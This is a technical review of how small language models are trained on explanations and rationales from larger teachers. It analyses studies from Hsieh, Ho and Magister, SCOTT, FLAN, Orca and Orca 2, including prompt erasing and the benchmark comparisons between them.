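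Li and colleagues' results show how much of a small model's advantage over a larger one can come from fine-tuning alone. On CommonsenseQA, a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained with explanations scored 82.5%, against 73.7% for GPT-3 with chain-of-thought prompts. The same T5 scored 81.8% when trained only on answers, so the explanations added less than one of the nearly nine points. GPT-3 scored 80.6% when it answered directly, so chain-of-thought prompting lowered its score. Hsieh and colleagues also used chain-of-thought prompts for their baseline, PaLM, which may have made it easier to beat on the three datasets without arithmetic.

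Their results without human answers are harder to dismiss. The student trained on PaLM's own answers and rationales, and the 11-billion-parameter version still beat PaLM on three of the four datasets. Presumably PaLM's mistakes were irregular enough for the student to learn the pattern behind the correct answers. On SVAMP, the student did worse than PaLM until the researchers added problems from ASDiv, a similar dataset. It then matched PaLM, but a student trained on PaLM's answers without the rationales did not, even with the same extra problems.

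### Writing the rationale first

A student can also write a rationale before its answer, as a large model does under chain-of-thought prompting. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, trained small GPT-3 models to do this on 12 reasoning tasks. They told the 175-billion-parameter version to think step by step, threw away every response with a wrong final answer, and fine-tuned the students on the rest. In some runs the teacher wrote up to 64 different rationales for each question. These are some of the results for the largest student, with 6.7 billion parameters:

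| Test | Worked examples in prompt, no training | Trained on answers | One rationale per question | Several rationales per question | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 10.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP | 11.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| Date Understanding | 12.8 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| StrategyQA | 54.7 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 24.7 | 76.2 | 56.8 | – | 61.8 |

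Training on a single rationale per question beat answer-only training on seven of the 12 tasks. On MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, answer-only training closed 7% of the gap to the teacher, one rationale per question closed 34%, and 64 rationales per question closed 63%. The student did better than its teacher on Date Understanding. But writing a rationale first lowered its accuracy by 19 points on CommonsenseQA and by ten on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on scattered facts.

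A correct answer also doesn't reliably mean a correct rationale. Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the Date Understanding responses that had passed their filter. Removing the faulty rationales did not clearly help, and their tests suggest that even these were useful for training.

In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) improved PaLM's rationales by showing it the correct answer first. On GSM8K, this raised the share of rationales that ended in the right answer from 60% to 79%. When the researchers compared a sample, they found that PaLM had mostly repaired a missing or mistaken step rather than copying the answer onto the same faulty reasoning. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on the correct rationales scored 22.0% on GSM8K, compared with 8.1% after training on answers alone. PaLM scored 56.9%.

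Using a calculator to redo every sum in the student's rationales then raised its score to 38.2%. PaLM gained less than two points from the same correction. So in many of the problems the student got wrong, it had set up the right steps but made arithmetic mistakes. A student that writes only an answer can't be corrected this way, because it leaves no sums to redo.

They write that their method raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 68.1% to 72.0%, but according to their results table, the higher score came from training on the reasoning steps supplied with the dataset. The student trained on PaLM's rationales scored 67.2%, slightly below answer-only training, and the one trained on GPT-3's scored 63.8%. This agrees with what Ho and colleagues found on the same dataset.

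Newer and stronger students show the same division. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B to write a rationale before each answer on 18 datasets, using 20,000 examples from GPT-3.5 per dataset. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets, including most of those on sentiment, paraphrase and inference. The gain was largest where answer-only training did worst. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with other students and teachers, rationales still harmed performance on some tasks.

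Part of the harm comes from the training loss. If a one-token answer follows the 15-token rationale about Jesse's carpet and every token counts equally, the answer makes up only a sixteenth of what the student trains on. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining rationales and answers. The students were Qwen1.5 models trained on Chinese language-understanding tasks, with rationales from Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks.

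| Student | Answers only | Rationale, then answer | Answer, then rationale | Two tasks, all tokens weighted equally | Two tasks, separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 73.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| 7B | 88.5 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| 32B | 91.4 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

Only the version with separate losses, which is closest to Hsieh and colleagues' design, beat answer-only training at every size. Its advantage was 3.6 points for the smallest student and about a third of a point for the others.

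Shi and colleagues also looked at cases where the 7-billion-parameter student answered correctly without a rationale but incorrectly when it wrote one first. In most of these cases the student misread the text, and in few did its logic fail. These tasks usually depend on one or two key phrases, and a student that comments on the whole passage has more chances to misread something. In arithmetic, by contrast, each written step produces a result that the student needs for the next. This difference seems to best explain why the same training helps so much with MultiArith and hurts with CommonsenseQA.

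### Making the answer depend on the rationale

Some developers want rationales so that users can see why the model gave its answer. Hsieh and colleagues' design can't guarantee this, because the student produces the rationale and the answer separately. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a student that writes the rationale first can learn a shortcut from question to answer and ignore the rationale.

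They blame the teacher as well. In a sample of 100 rationales by GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, their own teacher, GPT-NeoX, explained that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. To get better rationales, they scored each candidate token $t_i$ by how much more likely it became when the teacher knew the correct answer $a^*$ instead of a wrong or empty one $a'$:

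$$G(t_i \mid a^*) = \log\frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $q$ is the question. The method adds this score to the token's ordinary log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This makes bland remarks that fit any answer less likely to be chosen. Human judges found that 63% of the resulting rationales supported the answer, up from 48%.

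In the consistency training that came next, the researchers asked the teacher to justify a wrong answer, then trained the student to give that answer when shown the rationale. Because the same question now had different target answers, the student could match both only by reading the rationale. A "[Counterfactual]" marker distinguished these examples from the ordinary ones.

The 3-billion-parameter T5 trained this way was about as accurate as the other students, and its rationales were a better guide to its answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers measured this by how much a rationale helped a separate model to predict what the student would answer. Larger students were more accurate but followed their rationales less closely. That accuracy barely moved is telling, since it suggests that students on these tasks had not needed the rationale to find the answer. (Later researchers have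 shuffled and moved the reasoning to test this more directly.)

### What specialising costs

For a single task with few labelled examples, training on rationales is a fairly safe way to reduce the data needed, provided that the answer has its own loss term or the task takes several steps. However, most of these experiments trained and tested the student on one task at a time, as Magister and colleagues say of their own, so they provide little evidence about how the training affected the student's other abilities.

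In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) used FlanT5 models as students. Google had already trained these versions of T5 to follow instructions. The teacher, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, wrote 40 solutions to each of the roughly 7,000 GSM8K training problems, and the researchers kept the 130,000 that reached the right answer. They tested the students on GSM8K, three other sets of word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 varied reasoning tasks.

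| Test | 3B before | 3B after | 11B before | 11B after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.5 | 22.4 | 16.1 | 27.1 | 63.1 |
| MultiArith | 24.0 | 42.3 | 51.7 | 63.0 | 95.8 |
| ASDiv | 20.7 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 80.4 |
| SVAMP | 17.7 | 23.8 | 39.7 | 35.6 | 76.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 39.9 | 3.2 | 47.4 | 19.6 | 56.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with reasoning | 35.8 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 73.9 |

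The larger student closed 23% of the gap on GSM8K, and some of the gain carried over to two of the three other mathematics sets. But it lost more than half of its score on BIG-Bench Hard when it answered directly, and all of it when it reasoned first. Fu and colleagues attribute this to capacity, arguing that a large model can be good at many things, while a small one has to give up general ability to become good at mathematics.

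Fu and colleagues' own training curves fit this account poorly. If the student were trading one ability for the other, the losses should have grown along with the gains, but its ability to reason through BIG-Bench Hard had vanished by the first checkpoint they tested, while its mathematics improved gradually over the rest of training. The score of exactly zero is also suspicious, because some of the tasks ask for a yes or a no, and even a model that guessed would get some of them right. The student seems to have stopped giving answers in a form that the test could mark. Fu and colleagues also found that training without worked examples in the prompt gradually destroys a student's ability to use them, which shows how sensitive these models are to format. Because they trained only on mathematics, the experiment is a clear warning about narrow fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish that a small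 model can't have both abilities.

Even within a task, students could fail on examples longer than those they were trained on. Magister and colleagues trained a student to join the last letters of two words, and it scored zero on three words, whether or not it was trained on rationales. They also trained a student to track a coin through two flips. Rationales raised its accuracy on three flips from 13% to 87% but did not help with four.

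Results are more hopeful when students train on many tasks at once. Shi and colleagues trained students on all their Chinese datasets except those for one type of task, then tested them on that type. In reading comprehension, the 0.5-billion-parameter student rose from 15.0% to 28.2% with answers alone and to 39.4% with rationales. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 72.2% to 80.8% with answers alone and to 81.4% with rationales, so rationales added only 0.6 points. All of these tasks tested understanding of short texts, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. They did not test whether training on explanations of every kind, as Microsoft's Orca did, makes a student better at reasoning in general.

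## The case for explanation tuning: Orca

In June 2023, weeks after Gudibande and colleagues published their critique, Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Orca. They trained this 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about six million answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, having asked both teachers to explain their answers. Later that year, much of the same team set out the reasons for this method, which they call explanation tuning, in *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023). They accept that students often copy a teacher's style and still get the answer wrong, but they blame the training text. They argue that a terse answer may hide complex reasoning, which leaves the student little to generalise from.

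### How the researchers elicited explanations

Orca's queries came from FLAN, a Google collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. FLAN's answers are short, averaging 31 tokens in the sample that Wang and colleagues used. The Orca team took queries from four of FLAN's five parts, leaving out dialogue, and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write new answers.

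The researchers wrote general-purpose system messages, such as "think step-by-step" and "generate detailed answers", and combined them with the queries to get explanations from GPT-4. Each training example has a system message, a query and a response. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the response, except that the student's input includes the system message as well as the query. GPT-4 responds differently to different messages, so $N$ messages and $M$ kinds of query can yield up to $M \times N$ kinds of response without any new queries.

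Mitra and colleagues show how GPT-4 answered one FLAN query under several system messages. Here is one of the results, reworded and shortened:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System message | Think step by step. |
| Query | Put these sentences in order to make a story, and give the order as numbers. 1: He was afraid until he heard she was fine. 2: The bad accidents he often saw upset him. 3: One day he had to go to a crash. 4: Bruce was a traffic policeman. 5: He knew the car at once as his friend Tanya's. |
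| Response | The story opens with 4. The next event is 3, then 5, then 2. It ends with 1. The order is 43521. |

The response has steps but no reasons for them, and the order is wrong. Sentence 2 describes what Bruce usually felt, so it belongs before the call, which makes the right order 42351. When the message included an instruction to explain the answer, GPT-4 wrote 43152, which is also wrong, and then gave an explanation that put the sentences in the right order. The explanation came after the answer, too late to help, much as in Wei and colleagues' experiment with reasoning written after the answer. A student trained on that response would be learning from an explanation that contradicts the answer.

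A general request for an explanation doesn't reliably produce a useful one. Mitra and colleagues concluded that the system message should depend on the task, and built Orca 2 on that idea.

### ChatGPT first, then GPT-4

The student trained on five million responses from ChatGPT and then on one million from GPT-4, an order that the team called progressive learning.

The general argument for an intermediate teacher is older. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) trained a tiny image classifier with two convolutional layers on the outputs of similar networks with four to ten. The bigger teachers were more accurate, but beyond a certain size they produced worse students. The researchers suggest that a small student can't mimic a very complex teacher, and point out that a large teacher is more certain of its predictions, which leaves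 less information in the small probabilities it assigns to other classes. They trained a medium-sized "teacher assistant" on the large network's outputs, then had the assistant teach the student. This raised the student's accuracy from 72.6% to 73.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 66.6% to 67.4% on the larger ImageNet.

These gains are small, and only part of the argument applies to Orca. Orca's student saw its teachers' text but not their probabilities, so the teacher's certainty can't have mattered in the same way. Mirzadeh and colleagues' student also learned only from the assistant, while Orca learned from both of its teachers. It is still plausible that a 13-billion-parameter model can follow ChatGPT's explanations more easily than GPT-4's, but that claim needs its own evidence. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) does confirm that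 the choice of teacher matters. It paired five students with eleven reasoning models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the students' results varied significantly with the pairing.

A fair test of the training order would keep the amount of data the same, either by replacing ChatGPT's five million responses with five million more from GPT-4 or by shuffling all six million together. A student trained only on GPT-4's million responses would have no intermediate teacher, but it would also have a sixth of the data, so either difference could explain a worse result.

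### How much of the gap Orca closed

Mitra and colleagues retested Orca alongside its successor, without worked examples in the prompt. They did not test the original LLaMA, so the table takes its baseline scores from other papers. For BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval (a collection of admission tests and professional exams), it uses scores from *Llama 2*, in which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave the base model three to five examples. For MMLU and GSM8K, it uses scores from Wang and colleagues, who gave no examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K.

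| Test | LLaMA 13B | Orca | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gap closed to ChatGPT | Gap closed to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.0 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 69.0 | 59% | 34% |
| AGIEval | 33.9 | 45.7 | 53.1 | – | 61% | – |
| MMLU | 42.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 | 80.6 | 43% | 30% |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 26.5 | 79.4 | 85.5 | 18% | 17% |

These percentages are rough. The examples in LLaMA's prompt probably raised its score, which would make Orca's gain look too small. With Wang and colleagues' slightly higher baseline of 39.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, Orca closed 53% of the gap to ChatGPT and 29% of the gap to GPT-4.

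The teacher's score is even less stable. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the original Orca paper's results on BIG-Bench Hard, where ChatGPT scored only 48.9. Against that score, Orca's retest result would close 91% of the gap. Orca therefore looks almost level with ChatGPT or well behind it, depending on which ChatGPT score one uses. The retest is the better comparison because one team tested all the models with the same procedure.

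Even by the less flattering figures, Orca's results are hard to reconcile with the view that broad imitation transfers only style. Gudibande and colleagues' student models impressed judges but did poorly on benchmarks, while Orca showed roughly the opposite pattern. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of ten, Orca scored 5.9, behind two other 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2-Chat (6.6) and WizardLM (6.4), which both had the advantage of being built on the newer LLaMA 2. Yet on BIG-Bench Hard, Orca scored 47.8, against 33.9 for LLaMA-2-Chat and 38.5 for WizardLM.

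Orca's mathematics result is surprisingly weak, given that rationales had helped students most in mathematics. It scored 26.5 on GSM8K, no better than Wang and colleagues' ShareGPT student and far below their student trained on human-written reasoning, though both of those students had worked examples in the prompt. Kim and colleagues list GSM8K among the nine FLAN datasets that come with written reasoning, so Orca may even have trained on some of its problems. Training on explanations of every kind of task evidently did not make up for having too little worked mathematics.

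Orca was also more likely than its teachers to add invented content when working from a supplied text. Mitra and colleagues had models summarise medical consultations and meetings and answer questions from web pages, then used GPT-4 to check for invented content. They reported a hallucination rate of 22.7% for Orca, compared with 6.4% for ChatGPT and 2.8% for GPT-4. Orca's rate was highest on the consultations, at 42.7% compared with ChatGPT's 3.4%. WizardLM and LLaMA-2-Chat had higher average rates than Orca, so training on explanations doesn't seem to have made hallucination unusually common.

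On ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, Orca correctly classified 54% of the toxic statements and 39% of the harmless ones, too few for it to work as a content filter. Part of the problem was that Orca didn't always follow instructions. Only 79% of its answers were in the requested format, compared with at least 96% for LLaMA-2-Chat and WizardLM.

### What the lead over Vicuna means

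Orca scored about twice as high as Vicuna on BIG-Bench Hard, but the results for individual tasks make this less convincing as evidence that training on explanations works better than training on chat transcripts. In the table, the scores for Vicuna and for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which Google trained on FLAN's own answers, come from Kim and colleagues. The others come from Mitra and colleagues' retest.

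| Task | Guessing | Vicuna | Flan-T5 | Orca | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking three swapped objects | 33 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 35.2 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 14 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 32.4 | 50.4 |
| Deducing the order of seven objects | 14 | 1.2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 35.2 | 52.0 |
| Deciding who is lying | 50 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| Working out when someone was free | 25 | 16.0 | 28.8 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 95.6 |
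| Average of all 23 tasks | | 23.3 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 69.0 |

Vicuna did worse than guessing on all five tasks. On the deduction task with seven options, it was right only 1.2% of the time. Poor deduction alone can't explain a score that low, so Vicuna must often have failed to name an option in a form that the scoring could recognise. The retest had the same weakness. WizardLM scored zero on judging whether an argument is valid, which is a choice between two answers.

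Worked examples in the prompt show a model what form its answer should take. Wang and colleagues' ShareGPT student, which closely resembles Vicuna, scored 40.4 on BIG-Bench Hard when given three examples. Measured against that score, Orca's lead over chat imitation shrinks from more than 24 points to about seven. Orca had practiced choosing an option on FLAN's many multiple-choice questions, while Vicuna had trained on open-ended chat.

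Orca's scores are uneven across tasks. In the tracking tasks, people holding different balls swap them in pairs, and the model must say who ends up with which. Writing down each swap should help a great deal, but Orca did no better than guessing. This may be because the researchers left the system message empty apart from instructions about the answer's format. Orca had learned to explain itself when a system message asked it to, so it may often have answered directly. On the scheduling task, by contrast, Orca matched ChatGPT and scored more than twice as high as Flan-T5.

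### Explanations, tasks or volume

Orca's training data differed from Vicuna's in the choice of tasks, the number of responses and the explanations, and any of these could have produced Orca's lead. Wang and colleagues' version of the ShareGPT data holds about 540,000 responses, so Orca had about 11 times as many. The ShareGPT responses averaged 358 tokens, long enough to include a good deal of explanation, so Vicuna was not trained on bare answers.

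The main evidence for the choice of tasks is Flan-T5. It was trained without any output from ChatGPT or GPT-4, and mostly on short answers, yet its average was within a point of Orca's. Kim and colleagues suspect that training on academic datasets prepares a model for such tests better than training on chat does. The comparison favours Flan-T5, because they took the option to which it assigned the highest probability, so its answer was always valid, while Orca had to write an answer that the scoring program could find. The two models also started from different base models. Still, Flan-T5 shows that a model can score 47 on this benchmark without GPT-4's explanations.

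Wang and colleagues' experiments come closest to a proper control, because they started from the same LLaMA model as Orca. They trained one student model on 100,000 FLAN examples with the original short answers.

| Test | Untrained | FLAN answers | ShareGPT | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 50.6 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 20.0 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 47.8 |

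On MMLU, training on short answers to a small sample of FLAN raised scores by 8.3 points, compared with 11.5 for Orca. The explanations can therefore account for little of Orca's gain, even before allowing for the fact that Orca had 60 times as much data. The case for explanations is stronger on BIG-Bench Hard, where short answers added only 1.5 points and Orca gained 8.5. The test conditions may exaggerate this difference, because Wang and colleagues had their student models reason before answering, which doesn't suit a model trained on short answers. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Flan-T5's score fell from 47.1 to 43.3 when it had to reason first.

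Kim and colleagues also tested more directly what explanations add. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the correct answers and had it produce 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 of the FLAN tasks. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on these rationales scored 40.0 on a slightly larger version of BIG-Bench Hard when it reasoned before answering. Flan-T5, trained from the same base model on eight times as many examples but few rationales, scored 41.0 when it answered directly. Training Flan-T5 further on the rationales raised its score to 42.6, a gain of only 1.6 points.

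The same researchers got a much larger effect in a second experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on rationales for only 163 tasks and tested it on eleven datasets of inference, sentence completion and word meaning. It averaged 59.9, compared with 51.4 for T0, which had the same base model and was trained on answers to those tasks. It also trained on only about a nineteenth as many examples. With the tasks held roughly constant, the benefit of rationales therefore ranged from almost nothing to more than eight points. Codex's rationales were probably poorer than GPT-4's explanations, so Orca may have gained more from its text, but none of these gains comes near its 24-point lead over Vicuna.

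The variety of tasks matters for explanations too. Kim and colleagues found that 10,000 rationales spread over 1,060 tasks improved Flan-T5 more than 180,000 rationales from nine tasks. Written reasoning was also only one of several necessary components of FLAN. Longpre and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained a 3-billion-parameter T5. Without the datasets of written reasoning, its score on BIG-Bench Hard when it reasoned before answering fell from 33.9 to 18.2. The score fell to 15.7 when they instead removed the reversed tasks, in which a model might write a question to fit an answer, and to 13.8 without careful balancing of the sources.

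Many researchers nonetheless credit Orca's success to its explanations. *QVAC Genesis III* (Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites Orca as showing that progressive learning from GPT-4's detailed explanations substantially improves reasoning in small models. Orca did improve substantially, but the comparisons with Vicuna, WizardLM and LLaMA-2-Chat can't show why. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require a second LLaMA trained on the same six million queries with bare answers, and Mitra and colleagues didn't test one. Orca's results are therefore good evidence for the whole recipe but only suggestive evidence for explanations. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) later used a control of this kind by switching one teacher's reasoning mode on and off for identical prompts.

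Later research makes it more likely that the explanations contributed to Orca's performance. The 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites several studies in which models fine-tuned without written reasoning did much worse or generalised poorly. It also concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount. If that was true of Orca, the amount of data alone is a poor explanation for its seven-point lead on BIG-Bench Hard over the student trained on FLAN's short answers.

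## The case for teaching a choice of strategy: Orca 2 and its successors

The first Orca learned from explanations that GPT-4 wrote in response to general instructions, whatever the task. Microsoft released Orca 2 in November 2023, based on the idea that different tasks and different models call for different methods. Mitra and colleagues argue that the teacher's own choice of method is a poor guide for the student, because GPT-4 can often answer a hard question directly while a small model may need to break it into steps. A student that copies GPT-4's direct answers could therefore learn a method it can't use, even if every answer is correct.

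### A method for each kind of task

The researchers wanted the student to master several strategies and to pick one without being told which to use. The table lists four of the strategies they name, each with an answer from Orca 2 that seems to follow it.

| Strategy | How the response proceeds | An answer from Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Gives the answer at once | Names the missing last word of a passage |
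| Step by step | Works through the problem in order | A 150-mile drive at 75 mph takes 2 hours each way. With 6 hours at the museum, Jack is away for 10 hours. |
| Recall, reason, generate | Lists relevant facts, reasons from them, then answers | Notes that worms need air and moisture, then rules out a worm box that would deprive them of both |
| Extract, generate | Picks out the relevant parts of a supplied text, then writes from them | Lists what a patient told her doctor about her knee, then summarises it |

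To assign the strategies, the researchers took about 602,000 queries from 1,448 FLAN tasks. They sorted the tasks by hand into 23 categories, such as logic and reading comprehension, and then into 126 sub-categories, each meant to be narrow enough that one set of instructions would suit all its tasks. They chose the strategies "guided by the performance of Orca", using that performance as a proxy for what a small model could do.

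People chose the strategy for each type of task, without considering how hard each question was. They also used the same data to train the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter students, which seems inconsistent with the argument that the best strategy depends on the size of the model.

### Erasing the prompt

For each sub-category the researchers wrote detailed instructions and used them to get responses from the teacher. They then removed the instructions before training the student, a step they call prompt erasing. Their example is the story about Bruce the traffic policeman, which GPT-4 had put in the wrong order when asked simply to think step by step. With detailed instructions it got the order right. Here is the result, reworded and shortened:

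| Part | Teacher | Student in training |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Identify the theme. Look for causes and effects. Find the sentence that could open the story. Arrange the rest. Give the order as digits. | You are Orca, a cautious and helpful assistant. Follow instructions carefully. |
| Query | Put these five sentences in order to make a story. | The same |
| Response | The theme is a policeman at an accident involving his friend. He is called to the scene, so he recognises her car, so he is afraid. The story opens with 4. The order is 42351. | The same, as the text to predict |

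The training loss can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P_S(r_i \mid g, q_i), \qquad r_i \sim P_T(\,\cdot \mid s_{c(i)}, q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $c(i)$ its sub-category and $s_{c(i)}$ the detailed instructions for that sub-category. The teacher $P_T$ receives those instructions when it writes the response $r_i$, but the student $P_S$ receives the generic message $g$ in their place. In the first Orca's training, the student received the same system message as the teacher.

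Because $g$ never changes, it gives the student no information about whether to open with a theme, an equation or a bare answer. The student has to predict the opening from the query, which amounts to choosing a strategy. Once the response begins with "The theme is", the rest of the method follows fairly naturally.

The general technique is older than Orca 2. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it as context distillation, a way to give a model the benefits of a long prompt without taking up space in its context window. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses it, giving the teacher a question with a marking rubric and the student only the question.

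### Orca 2 against larger models

The students were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. They trained first on FLAN's own answers, then on the first Orca's five million ChatGPT responses, and finally on the first Orca's one million GPT-4 responses together with 817,000 new examples. The new examples included FLAN queries, about 160,000 mathematics problems, 55,000 queries with worked examples and 2,000 invented conversations between doctors and patients.

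These scores come from the same retest by Mitra and colleagues as the first Orca's, with an empty system message:

| Test | Orca 13B | Orca 2 7B | Orca 2 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | WizardLM 70B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 47.8 | 45.9 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 69.0 |
| AGIEval | 45.7 | 45.1 | 49.9 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 53.1 | – |
| MMLU | 53.8 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 68.9 | 80.6 |
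| GSM8K | 26.5 | 47.2 | 59.1 | 52.0 | 73.2 | 79.4 | 85.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 74.7 | 78.4 | 83.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 84.7 | 93.3 |
| MT-Bench (out of ten) | 5.92 | 5.65 | 6.15 | 6.82 | 7.76 | 8.01 | 9.04 |

The 13-billion-parameter model beat LLaMA-2-Chat, which is five times larger, on four of the six tests and came within a point of it on MMLU. However, its training data included questions from the GSM8K and ARC training sets. LLaMA-2-Chat was also built for conversation and did better at it.

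Despite a newer base model and more data, Orca 2 beat the first Orca by only 2.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard and about four on AGIEval and MMLU. Its score on GSM8K more than doubled, but the researchers had added 160,000 math problems to the training data. If learning to choose a strategy helped greatly across tasks, one would expect a larger gain on BIG-Bench Hard, whose 23 tasks call for quite different methods.

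LLaMA 2 scored 28.7 on GSM8K and 54.8 on MMLU. From that baseline, the larger Orca 2 model closed 54% of the gap to GPT-4 on GSM8K but only 11% on MMLU, though the true MMLU gain is probably larger because the baseline prompt included worked examples. This fits a limit that the researchers concede. Like Gudibande and colleagues, they think fine-tuning doesn't necessarily give a model new knowledge, so they suggest using Orca 2 to reason over text supplied in the prompt, or specialising it in a narrow field.

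### Did the student learn to choose?

No experiment in the Orca 2 paper isolates the effect of prompt erasing, because the researchers did not train a second student on the same responses with the detailed instructions left in. In the closest experiment, they added 5,000 story-ordering examples with erased prompts to the training data, then compared the student on new stories with GPT-4 under several system messages and with other small models. This comparison can show the value of training on the task, but not what erasing the prompt contributed.

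Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had measured the effect of removing instructions in a simpler setting. An 11-billion-parameter T5 served as both teacher and student. The teacher received a task description with four examples, while the student received only the raw input. Over ten tasks, training raised the student's score for overlap with the reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, closing 75% of the gap to the teacher's 43.4. A model can evidently absorb instructions into its weights. However, the student started so low because its input did not state the task, whereas Orca 2's queries do.

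Another experiment by Snell and colleagues suggests how a student could appear to choose well without judging the problem. They gave each of four classification tasks a number and trained the student to do whichever task the number indicated. When each task always came with its own kind of text, the student largely ignored the numbers. Given the wrong number, it still did the text's usual task with 61% accuracy. Mixing the texts across tasks cut that accuracy to 16%.

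Orca 2 is open to a similar shortcut. Bruce's story came with a paragraph explaining the exercise, and every task in its sub-category was meant to share one set of instructions. The student could learn to link the wording of that paragraph to the method in those instructions. This would work well on familiar exercises but help little with a new kind of problem.

A student that chooses its strategy from the question should perform about the same with or without a system message that contains no strategy, but Orca 2 did not. The table compares the 13-billion-parameter model's results with an empty system message and with the generic "cautious" one from its training.

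| Test | Empty message | Cautious message |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.1 | 65.7 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | 10.8 | 50.8 |
| Tracking three swapped objects | 46.8 | 34.8 |
| Easy school science | 92.9 | 85.3 |
| Invented content in meeting summaries (lower is better) | 11.7 | 48.9 |

The cautious message seems to have become a cue for longer reasoning, which helped with arithmetic but hurt elsewhere. Answer format probably explains some of the differences, since 10.8% is far below chance on a question with two possible answers. The cautious column is arguably the fairer test, because most of the new training data used that message, and the student's average on the six reasoning benchmarks was 2.4 points higher with it. But a student that had learned when to reason at length would not have lost more than seven points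 on easy science questions.

The summaries got worse because the student reasoned beyond the source, and the researchers found that much of what it added was true but unsupported by the text. The judge, GPT-4, was also strict. In one doctor's note, it flagged "knee joint" because the conversation mentioned only a knee.

Choosing a suitable method also does not guarantee using it properly. In one of the object-tracking problems, Orca 2 sensibly wrote out all five swaps, but twice described a player handing over a ball they had already given away. The answer was still right because neither mistake affected the ball in the question.

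Later research supports Orca 2's premise more than its method of teaching the choice of strategy. In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning styles across 15 models and found that styles that search through several branches help on open-ended puzzles but fail on smaller models. They then tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the best style before answering. Supervised fine-tuning produced only shallow preferences for certain styles. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalized length did better.

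Other researchers have made the choice separately for each question. *Long or short CoT?* (2025) tries every question with both short and long reasoning, labels it "short" if short reasoning succeeds and "long" if only long reasoning does, then trains a model to predict the label. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes a model on both lengths, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it which to choose. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) examines whether long reasoning suits small students at all.

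### Safety and other limits

Orca 2 was trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to make a model decline harmful requests. Mitra and colleagues suspect that it learned some caution from its teachers, whose output had also passed through content filters. On ToxiGen, the 13-billion-parameter version correctly classified 77% of toxic statements and 78% of harmless ones, far better than the first Orca.

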